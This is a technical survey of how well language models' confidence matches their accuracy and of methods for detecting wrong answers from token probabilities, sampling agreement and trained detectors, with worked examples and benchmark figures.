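Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues ran this test at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using four pretrained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks; MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects; and three smaller sets. The largest models were well calibrated, even on difficult logic problems and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with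 model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was worse when the model had to write out its choice instead of giving a letter, and when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely. Adding 20 solved examples did not help. So a model can compare the listed options quite well and still be poor at recognizing that all of them are wrong.

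Most answers aren't chosen from a list of options, so Kadavath and colleagues turned free answers into a two-option test. They first have the model answer the question. In a second prompt, they show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". It is an output-level signal, but it takes a second run of the model.

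"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tests P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct, on trivia, missing words, arithmetic, school mathematics and short Python programs. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, but AUROC improved much less, so the examples mainly taught the model how to use the probability scale. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before the judgement clearly improved results on the short-answer tasks, but helped less with programs and mathematics.

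The same researchers trained the models to estimate P(IK), the probability of knowing the answer, from the question alone. This training changed the whole network, rather than fitting a probe to a frozen model. After training on trivia only, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, 0.928 on arithmetic and 0.606 on missing words. Its ability to rank questions mostly carried over to arithmetic, but its probabilities there were inaccurate. Their Brier score, the mean squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where lower is better, was 0.194, and fell to 0.042 once the training included arithmetic.

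### GPT-4 before and after post-training, 2023

In 2023 OpenAI measured GPT-4's ECE on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It rose from 0.007 to 0.074, close to the ECE in the three-bin example. OpenAI plotted the probabilities of all four letters, and Kadavath and colleagues note that using only the top option gives a larger ECE. The increase is therefore more informative than comparing either figure with another study's.

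The size of the problem varied widely even among models of that period. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability, so a threshold that works for one model can fail for its predecessor.

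### Calibration over meanings

Letters avoid the wording problem, but real answers don't. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured calibration after grouping answers by meaning. Their procedure at Apple has four steps:

1. Put five solved examples and the question in the prompt, and sample 50 answers at temperature 1.
2. Reduce each answer to a short form. For full sentences a second language model does this; for most of the mathematics a program extracts the result.
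3. Group equivalent answers, and take the largest group's share as the confidence.
4. Count the question as correct if the largest group matches the reference answer.

In the earlier example with two correct wordings, "Paris" at 50% and "the city of Paris" at 40%, this gives a confidence of 90%. (Semantic entropy, a related score, measures the spread over such groups.)

#### Why low loss should produce calibration

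Next-token training never mentions groups of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues explain their calibration through the loss. Suppose that on all questions where the model has 70% confidence, the largest group is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every answer in that group by 0.64 and rescale, and the group's total falls to 60%, with the balance between its wordings unchanged. The average loss on these questions drops by about 0.023 nats:

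0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

If a model is miscalibrated, a simple rule for remapping its confidence can therefore always lower the loss. The paper also proves the converse, so a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no remapping rule would lower the loss.

This doesn't yet apply to real models, which don't have perfect loss. The next step is to assume that pretraining makes every *easily learned* improvement. Earlier theoretical work proves a weaker version of this assumption.

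A decoder can lower the total probability of "Paris" answers only by changing its token probabilities one step at a time, starting with the first. It therefore has to estimate, before it has written anything, how likely it is to end up with a "Paris" answer. The paper proves that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if it had such estimates at every step, but not that training would produce that addition. The estimates are of the model's own future answer and don't require the correct one.

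We should therefore expect pretrained models to be calibrated on questions they answer directly. We should also expect that reinforcement learning can break this calibration, because it no longer minimizes the loss on text. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, can break it too, because the model often cannot predict where the reasoning will lead.

#### What the experiments found

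Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two of math problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level).

Nearly all pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a full sentence. Size made little difference, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. In the letter tests, larger models were better calibrated. Perhaps small models have more difficulty with the lettered format than with estimating how much their own answers vary, but these experiments don't test that.

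Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. The clearest comparison uses three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, that model fine-tuned on example answers, and the fine-tuned model after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this difference because fine-tuning on example answers keeps the next-token loss.

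With chain of thought, pretrained models became underconfident in mathematics. If 30 of 50 attempts give the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the model's confidence is 60%, but its most common answer is right. When this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100%, far above the confidence. Instruction-tuned models with chain of thought were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition problems.

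The researchers also tested their explanation more directly by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of each model's final answers on GSM8K. Calibration was usually poor where the add-on failed, which happened in the chain-of-thought runs and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This fits the theory well, although the evidence is 15 data points from one model family and one dataset.

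The result has a narrower use in error detection than the title suggests. It concerns how often an answer appears among 50 samples, which takes a lot of compute to measure, not the log-probability of the one answer a user receives. Nakkiran and colleagues grade the most common answer, which may not be the one the user received. Their theory also assumes questions like those in the training text. On questions that invite common misconceptions, like "Sydney" in the earlier example, a model can have low loss and still answer incorrectly, so they expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA. That doesn't contradict the good results for answer letters on TruthfulQA, because in that test the model saw the correct answer among the options.

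### Why a calibrated model still makes errors

A calibrated model that always answers and has an average confidence of 70% is wrong 30% of the time. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala made the stronger claim in 2023 that calibrated language models must sometimes generate false statements even if every statement in their training text is true.

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, which can't be inferred from patterns. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a fact that appears there only once. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source would give facts missing from the training text, according to the Good–Turing estimate from statistics. A calibrated model must also assign about 20% probability to birthday statements missing from that text. Nothing in the training text distinguishes the true ones from the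 far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and that the text resembles the training data. Its measure of calibration also differs from ECE on an exam, because it compares the probabilities of generated statements with how often they appear in the source.

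In 2025 Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang extended the argument to prompted answers and qualified its conclusion. A system can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it lacks the fact. But it then stops reproducing the distribution of its training text, so it isn't calibrated in the sense the proof requires. The theorem applies to pretrained text predictors and need not apply to an assistant.

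The errors that the proof guarantees are also the easier kind to detect. A model that has learned nothing about a person's birthday should spread its probability over hundreds of dates, so whichever date it writes has a low probability. The proof does not imply that a model must ever assign high probability to a wrong answer.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Suppose option A has a 70% chance of being right and option B has 30%. Next-token training moves the model towards exactly these probabilities, but a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is maximised by always picking A. A model that samples in proportion to the probabilities gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 per question, while one that always picks A gets 0.7. Training on this reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, so the model's output no longer reflects the 30%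 chance that B is right.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured the effect by fine-tuning Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 CommonsenseQA questions, each in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to output the correct answer letter. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method common for reasoning models, samples several answers per question and reinforces those that score above their average. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave its final answer letter, after any reasoning.

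| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, 1.7B | ECE, 1.7B | Accuracy, 8B | ECE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.5% | 0.299 | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised | 68.6% | 0.074 | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| GRPO with an added calibration loss | 73.7% | 0.160 | 82.4% | 0.106 |

GRPO lowers the ECE slightly because the model gets more answers right, while its confidence hardly changes. Accuracy and ECE add up to between 97 and 99% both before and after GRPO, and for a model that is overconfident in every bin, that sum is the average confidence. The models were already this overconfident when GRPO began, so the experiment shows that GRPO preserves the overconfidence rather than causing it. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning varies both the training method and whether the model reasons first, because the GRPO models reason before they answer and the supervised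 ones answer immediately.

To find the cause, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 reasoned answers per question from the original models. On CommonsenseQA, the models gave the final letter a probability above 0.99 in 98 to almost 100% of these answers, whether or not it was correct. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with text from another question that led to a different letter. The models switched to the new letter in 92 to 99% of cases, again with a probability close to 1.

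The final letter mostly copies the reasoning's conclusion, and its probability measures how clearly the text points to a letter. That makes it unsuitable as a detector's only signal. The calibration loss in the table's last row trains the model to spread probability more evenly across the letters when its answer is wrong. This helps, but supervised fine-tuning still has the lower ECE on this dataset.

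*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) draws a similar contrast, based on theory and tests of five models on seven tasks. It attributes overconfidence to reward exploitation under GRPO, DPO and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average AUROC of the confidence score from 0.806 to 0.879, so it improved the ranking of answers as well as their probabilities. The paper proposes supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning to make the confidence score reliable again.

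However, reinforcement learning does not have to make models overconfident. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the log-likelihood of what happened, which favours accurate probabilities. Standard GRPO still gave an ECE of 0.239 on synthetic data. Removing the step that divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group cut the ECE to 0.002, while accuracy stayed at 0.75 and AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.82. On data from a gene-editing screen, the same change cut the ECE from 0.292 to 0.036.

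Changing the reward can also improve calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score to the usual reward for correctness and reports better calibration without a loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Its models write their confidence as a number in the answer, so this is evidence about stated confidence, not token probabilities.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning worsened the ECE of the answer's probability in most settings, in one case from 0.047 to 0.200, but improved the ECE of agreement between samples in all 16 comparisons. Nakkiran and colleagues, by contrast, found that chain of thought worsened the calibration of sampled confidence. The results may differ because their pretrained models were well calibrated before reasoning, while in *The Cost of Reasoning*, Gemma3-4B's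 agreement score on visual mathematics had an ECE of 0.521 without reasoning and still had 0.268 with it.

### Temperature scaling

The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which doesn't change the model's weights. It divides all logits by a single constant *T*, chosen so that the probabilities best fit a set of answers with known labels. Sampling temperature uses the same arithmetic, but here the division only corrects the reported confidence.

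In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested temperature scaling on models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. On a question with two options, this temperature lowers confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 to 0.86, 0.76 and 0.64. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

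*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a "calibratable" regime from a "non-calibratable" one, which models enter as further fine-tuning improves their performance. For models in the second regime, it adds a penalty on calibration error during training.

Correcting the probabilities may not improve error detection. In a two-option test, dividing the logits by *T* changes the confidences but not how the answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. For example, a model that assigned 0.999 to every answer it chose and was right 80% of the time would have an AUROC of 0.5. A temperature of 5 would lower every confidence to 0.80 and bring the ECE to almost zero, but the AUROC would still be 0.5.

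According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Temperature scaling cannot change a confidence of exactly 1.0, and no formula applied to that number alone can separate the right answers in the group from the wrong ones. The paper's own calibration method, which first transforms the raw confidences, kept GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) at or below 0.048 on every benchmark. But ECE measures only how well confidence matches accuracy on average, and the method still assigns the same confidence to all the tied answers.

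Temperature scaling is certain to preserve the ranking of answers by confidence only when it acts on a single confidence score. When it rescales probabilities over more than two options, the ranking can change. Suppose the options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01 on one question, and 0.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13 on another. The top answer to the second question has slightly higher confidence. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.49 and 0.42, so the order reverses, because flattening moves more probability to three unlikely options than to one likely alternative. Whether such a change raises or lowers the AUROC depends on the data, so a study that rescales whole distributions should measure the AUROC again.

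## Error scores computed from token probabilities

A written answer has a probability for every token, unlike a multiple-choice letter, which has only one. Ranking written answers by risk requires a rule for combining these probabilities into one number, and the choice of rule matters most when the answers differ in length.

### Five scores and one example

Let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the probabilities that a model gave to the *n* tokens it wrote. Their product is the sequence probability, the chance that the model writes exactly this answer. The mean log-probability, (1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ₜ, adjusts for length. Its exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, whose reciprocal is the perplexity, so all three rank answers identically. The lowest token probability depends on a single token. The mean and maximum entropy over all steps are computed from the full next-token distributions, not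 just the probabilities of the written tokens.

Suppose a model writes five tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.99, followed by fifteen more at 0.95 each. To calculate the entropies, assume that the remaining 0.60 of probability at the fourth token is split evenly among six alternatives, and that the remainder at every other token goes to one or two alternatives.

| Score | First 5 tokens | All 20 tokens |
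|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean entropy (nats) | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Maximum entropy (nats) | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The padding adds no information about the doubtful fourth token, but it makes the answer look riskier by sequence probability and safer by geometric mean and mean entropy. The other two scores don't change. The product of the probabilities should fall if the extra tokens state further facts, since each is another chance of error, but not if they are filler. The lowest probability is unchanged here only because no added token has a probability below 0.40. A long real answer has more low-probability tokens than a short one, and many of them reflect only a choice of wording.

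Entropy can also differ between cases where the token has the same probability. The fourth token had a probability of 0.40, and the entropy there was 1.75 nats. If a single alternative had held the remaining 0.60, the entropy would have been 0.67 nats.

### Asking the model more than once

None of these scores accounts for meaning, so a model that splits its probability between two correct wordings appears uncertain about the fact. One way around this is to sample several answers to the same question and compare their meanings.

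Suppose that of ten differently worded answers, six name Paris, three name Lyon and one names Marseille. A simple agreement score is the share of answers in the largest group, here 60%. The number of distinct meanings is 3. The degree-matrix score, usually called Deg, is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. If similarity is 1 within a meaning and 0 otherwise, Deg is 1 − (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.54. If the split were eight, one and one, there would still be three meanings, but Deg would fall to 0.34. A related score, EigV, is a continuous version of the number of meanings, calculated from the same pairwise similarities.

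Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, adds up the probabilities within each group, and takes the entropy over the groups. In the earlier example with "Paris", "the city of Paris" and "Lyon", this leaves only the 0.33 nats of uncertainty about the city. Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Kuhn and Gal used a discrete version in *Nature* in 2024. It replaces each group's probability with the group's share of the samples, so it needs only the text. For the ten answers above, it comes to 0.90 nats.

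Semantic entropy takes extra computation. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it always requires several sampled answers. Grouping them takes another model, trained for natural language inference (NLI), which judges whether one text follows from another. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation that uses a fine-tuned DeBERTa-large for this. Checking every pair among ten answers in both directions takes 90 comparisons. Artefact, a company that publishes its own single-answer detector, estimates that ten samples take roughly ten times the compute, not counting the comparisons. Some researchers avoid the sampling by training probes to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state.

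Sampling can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten sampled answers are "Lyon", the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for the unanimous wrong answers in Wang's tests.

### Which scores lead on which tasks

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest older comparison. It uses LM-Polygraph, an open-source library that implements nearly thirty scores. The researchers tested the scores that need access to the model's internals on two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, using four question-answering datasets, two translation datasets and one dataset of news summaries.

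They measured success with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, they discarded the most suspect answers one by one and plotted the average quality of the rest. PRR is the area this curve gains over random discarding, divided by the area a perfect ranking would gain. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one, and negative if the better answers are discarded first.

Sequence probability did surprisingly well for something so simple. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions it was the best of all scores for Stable LM and the second best for Mistral. Scores based on sampling fell well behind there, since an answer of one letter leaves little room for variation. They were strong on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. On school mathematics, sequence probability trailed the best scores by a wide margin, and on summaries most scores computed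 from a single answer were no better than random. Vashurin and colleagues complain that many studies leave out sequence probability and compare new methods only with entropy scores, which often do worse. A table grouped by output length, covering all tasks and both models, shows where the simple scores stop working:

| PRR by output length in characters | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
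| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Mean entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Deg, with similarity from an NLI model | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Drawing ten samples gives no improvement for the shortest outputs, but for the longest, Deg has more than twice the PRR of any of the three single-answer scores. However, length and task change together in this table. Outputs of one or two characters are mostly answer letters, while the long ones are worked solutions, translations and summaries, so the decline may be due as much to the kind of task as to the number of tokens.

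The results also depend on how quality is measured. In translation, the NLI-based agreement scores clearly performed best when quality was measured with AlignScore, a model that checks whether one text supports another. With COMET, a metric built for translation, no method was clearly best overall, and the basic probability scores performed best for Mistral. AlignScore and the NLI-based scores both use a model to assess whether texts support each other, so shared errors may explain part of the advantage under AlignScore.

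In June 2026, Ou and colleagues compared 16 scores on answers that small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and DeepSeek-V3 gave without reasoning first. On the Qwen and Llama models, Deg and EigV had the best average ranks over seven measures of ranking, calibration and coverage, followed by sequence probability, the best of the scores that need only one answer. This agrees with the older benchmark, but the order is less stable than the average ranks suggest. With Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.710, above Deg and semantic entropy (both 0.699) and sequence probability (0.676). On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, perplexity reached 0.638 and Deg 0.546, although with so few problems each figure has an uncertainty of more than 0.04. On school mathematics, all of these scores had an AUROC below 0.5. The model got nearly every problem wrong, which left very few correct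 answers to rank.

### Entropy production rate

Averaging token scores over an answer loses information about which parts of the answer had uncertain predictions. Several newer methods keep more of that information. The simplest fits a weighted sum of the token scores and comes from *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025).

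These scores are computed from the log-probabilities of the 15 most probable tokens at each step. The entropy production rate (EPR) is the mean entropy computed from these alone, and it needs no labels. Leaving out the other tokens has little effect because their total probability is usually tiny. On 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small 3.1, the median total probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001.

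The supervised version, WEPR, splits each step's entropy into the contributions −*p* log₂ *p* of the first-ranked token, the second-ranked token and so on. For each rank, it takes the average contribution over the answer and also the maximum, because a single spike can mark where a fabrication begins. Using 15 ranks gives 30 features. A logistic regression learns a weight for each feature, plus a constant, from labeled answers.

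The researchers trained WEPR on TriviaQA only, with labels from a Gemma 3 model that compared each answer with the reference. On 1,333 answers that people also labelled, the two agreed 95.7% of the time. The baselines were SelfCheckGPT, which compares the answer with ten further samples, and HalluDetect, another classifier trained on token probabilities. These are the average AUROCs over four models of 8 to 24 billion parameters:

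| | SelfCheckGPT | EPR | HalluDetect | WEPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WebQuestions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Financial report, context missing | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Training clearly helps on TriviaQA. WEPR's AUROC drops by 0.15 on WebQuestions, which it was not trained on. EPR has no trained weights and drops by 0.12, so most of the loss comes from the dataset and only a little from weights that fail to transfer. The last row measures how well the detector identifies answers written without the relevant pages of a document, rather than wrong answers. The model answered 50 questions about one 81-page report with and without those pages. Its token probabilities may well be more spread out when it lacks the document, whether or not its answer is wrong.

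Computing the score takes about 80 microseconds once the log-probabilities are available, compared with at least 10 seconds for SelfCheckGPT. Performance levels off at about eight to ten log-probabilities per token, well within the number some commercial interfaces return. However, according to Artefact, where several of the researchers work, OpenAI returned log-probabilities for GPT-5.4 only with reasoning switched off, and Anthropic's interface returned none. Moslonka and colleagues report false alarms where a model spreads probability across several phrasings, especially at the start of an answer.

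### Calibrated Entropy Score

WEPR is trained on both correct and incorrect answers. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) instead measure how unusual an answer's entropies are compared with those of correct answers.

The procedure at JPMorganChase has three steps:

1. Collect the entropies of all tokens in a set of correct answers. For any value *z*, let *F*(*z*) be the share of these tokens with an entropy of at most *z*.
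2. For a new answer, compute the mean entropy and the maximum entropy.
3. The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) is √(*F*(mean) · *F*(maximum)).

In the five-token example, the mean was 0.50 and the maximum was 1.75. If 70% of the reference tokens lie below the mean and 98% lie below the maximum, the score is √(0.70 × 0.98) = 0.83. The fifteen padding tokens lower the mean to 0.28. If 55% of the reference tokens lie below that, the score falls to √(0.55 × 0.98) = 0.73, so confident tokens at the end of an output still lower the score.

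The maximum also depends on answer length. If a correct answer's *m* entropies are independent draws from the reference distribution, *F*(maximum) averages *m*/(*m* + 1), which is 0.83 for five tokens and 0.99 for a hundred. The second factor is therefore close to 1 for nearly all long answers and tends to be lower for shorter ones.

Step 1 needs labels to remove the wrong answers, but an unsupervised version skips this and uses every answer, assuming that errors are rare. For Llama 3 8B, the two versions' AUROCs are within 0.002 of each other on all eight datasets. *F* seems to work mainly by putting entropies on a common scale, and any large collection of the model's tokens provides such a scale.

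Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations and GPT-4.1 nano as the judge of correctness. They found that right and wrong answers had different entropy distributions in 72 of the 80 cases, but the largest gap between the two cumulative curves was usually small, with a median of 0.10. After subtracting the mean entropy, they found a significant difference in all 80 cases and concluded that the shape of the distribution carries information beyond the mean. However, subtracting the mean can itself create a difference. Confident tokens have entropies near zero in both right and wrong answers, so subtracting a larger mean from one group shifts its near-zero values away from the other's.

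In 43 of the 80 tests, CES beat every other score that uses one answer and no further queries. Its average rank among 17 methods was 6.29, close to the best (6.16) and comparable to methods that need several samples. The gain over older single-answer scores is tiny. Averaged over the eight datasets, the AUROC for Llama 3 8B is 0.665 with CES and 0.660 with perplexity, and for GPT-4o mini it is 0.678 and 0.674. The researchers also computed the AUROCs on the same answers that supplied the reference distribution. This matters little for the unsupervised version, which uses no labels. But they also compared 44 variants of the formula, and choosing the best one on the test data could easily account for a gain of this size.

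The paper proves that error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer, assuming that the entropies within an answer are independent and that wrong answers have a different distribution from right ones. The researchers point out that the two distributions can coincide if a model learned a falsehood from its training text, and then no test of this kind works. They also expect the score to weaken for answers shorter than about ten tokens, and many factual answers are that short.

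### HALT

EPR, WEPR and CES ignore token order, so shuffling an answer's tokens would not change these scores. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) instead treats the log-probabilities as a time series.

At each step, HALT takes the log-probability of the written token and those of the 19 best alternatives. It adds five computed features: the average of the 20 values, the written token's rank, the entropy with and without the written token, and the change since the last step in how evenly the written token and its strongest rival share the probability. A small recurrent network of about 5 million parameters processes the resulting 25 numbers per token in both directions. It then averages its internal vectors over the 15% of steps where they are largest and outputs the probability of a hallucination. The researchers count both unsupported facts and faulty reasoning as hallucinations. Because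 the network also runs backwards through the text, HALT needs the finished answer. (Scores averaged over a moving window, which some systems use on long chains of reasoning, can run during generation.)

HALT needs many labels. Its training set has about 60,000 labelled responses from chat, question answering, summarization and text written from data tables. The test set adds general knowledge and five kinds of reasoning task. The measure is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong answers and one for correct ones, each combining precision and recall. Unlike AUROC, macro-F1 depends on the threshold for flagging an answer as wrong.

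With log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, HALT reached a macro-F1 of 0.670. Logistic regression on whole-answer averages reached 0.430. Even when the researchers cut the input to one log-probability per step, HALT still had 0.593. They conclude that averaging throws away 12 to 24 points of useful signal. But weighted random guessing scores 0.507 on this test, so the regression's 0.430 mostly reflects a threshold that puts nearly every answer in one class. AUROC removes the threshold from the comparison. On RAGTruth, a set of labelled answers based on documents, the researchers report both measures:

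| RAGTruth | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Entropy of the alternatives | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| HALT | 0.66 | 0.71 |

HALT's lead over the better of the two simple scores shrinks from 0.29 to 0.04 when measured by AUROC. HALT was also trained on RAGTruth, while the simple scores need no training. Token order probably helps, but much less than the headline comparison suggests.

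The researchers got a stronger result from a classifier trained on only the text of the same responses. It scored 0.619 overall and did worse than HALT on every kind of task that neither had trained on, so the Llama log-probabilities carry information that the wording lacks. With log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, however, HALT scored only 0.627, hardly better than the text classifier. A trained detector also does not transfer between models. The Llama version's score fell to 0.540 when it received Qwen's log-probabilities.

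In most of these tests, the researchers computed the log-probabilities by running existing responses through a model that had not written them. On answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote itself, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, 0.65 on CoQA and 0.59 on news summaries. The published figures for SelfCheckGPT, with 20 further samples, are 0.65, 0.91 and 0.68, so neither method is reliable on all three.

### How labels and length change the ranking

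All of these results depend on a person or an automated method to decide which answers are wrong. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Language-model judges were the most common source of labels, at 39%, followed by measures of word overlap with a reference answer, at 28%. Only 9% of the papers used human labels. Of the 61 papers with automated labels, 14 checked them against human judgments.

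Word overlap is a poor test of whether an answer is correct. ROUGE-L, a popular measure, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of the answer and by the length of the reference, then combines the two fractions into one score. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" shares one word out of six and scores 0.29, so it counts as wrong at a threshold of 0.3. If the reference is that full sentence, "The capital of France is Lyon" scores 0.83 and counts as correct.

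This raises the AUROC of some error scores even when they have detected no error. With short references, long correct answers tend to get the label "wrong". Long answers also have a low sequence probability, as the padding example showed, so the score and the label agree because both depend on length. Andrea Santilli and colleagues identified this shared length bias in 2025. According to Ilia and Aziz's summary of their findings, the bias distorts comparisons less when the judge agrees well with people.

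*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that overlap labels systematically overstate how well detectors work on question answering. Every method's performance dropped steeply when the researchers replaced these labels with judgments from a language model that they had checked against people. The paper also reports that answer length alone can match complex detectors, but length did worse in tests of HALT and CES. On HALT's test set, length alone had an AUROC of 0.56 and HALT had 0.72. In the 80 tests of CES, generation length trailed CES by 0.085 on average. Still, length is trivial to compute, so a study needs to include it as a baseline to show that its detector adds anything.

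A better judge reduces the problem without removing it. Suppose a judge makes mistakes that have nothing to do with the error score. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, and *b* the share labelled correct that really are correct. Then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.92 becomes 0.84, and one of 0.67 becomes 0.64. The better score loses more, so random mistakes can hide its advantage, but they can't reverse the order.

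To test real automated judges, Ilia and Aziz had people label four Llama and Qwen models' answers to 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. They then ranked seven error scores by AUROC, first using the human labels and then using each automated judge's labels. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the best score by human labels was the confidence the model stated in words, with an AUROC of 0.92. With the good judges' labels, its AUROC was 0.11 lower on average, roughly the drop that random labeling mistakes would cause.

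For Qwen2.5 7B on the same questions, the best and worst scores by human labels nearly swapped places under the poor judges. The best, which measures how rarely further samples contradict the answer, fell from an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.71, with an average rank of 6.3 out of seven. The worst, entropy over whole sampled answers without grouping by meaning, rose from 0.67 to 0.96, with an average rank of 1.3. Random mistakes by the judges would only pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so their mistakes must have been correlated with the entropy score. This would happen if both depended on answer length, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

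With human labels, no score was consistently best. Across the 12 combinations of model and question type, stated confidence, P(True) and agreement with further samples each ranked first three times. Sequence probability, with or without adjustment for length, ranked first in the other three. Semantic entropy never ranked first, and the ungrouped entropy ranked last in nine. Each combination had only 100 answers, so small differences in rank mean little.

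Even judges that agreed well with people (F1 of 0.8 to 0.9) produced noticeably different rankings of the seven scores. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking whether a judge produces the same ranking of the error scores as human labels do. In their experiments, about 100 human labels per combination were enough to separate good judges from bad ones.

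## Token confidence over long chains of reasoning

A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before it gives an answer, and an average over that many tokens can hide a local failure. Suppose a confidence score is 15 throughout the chain of reasoning, except for 500 tokens where the algebra goes wrong and it drops to 9. The average over the whole chain falls only to 14.85, while the average over a 2,048-token window containing the error falls to about 13.5. The full average also can't be computed until the model has finished writing, so it can't be used to stop a bad chain early.

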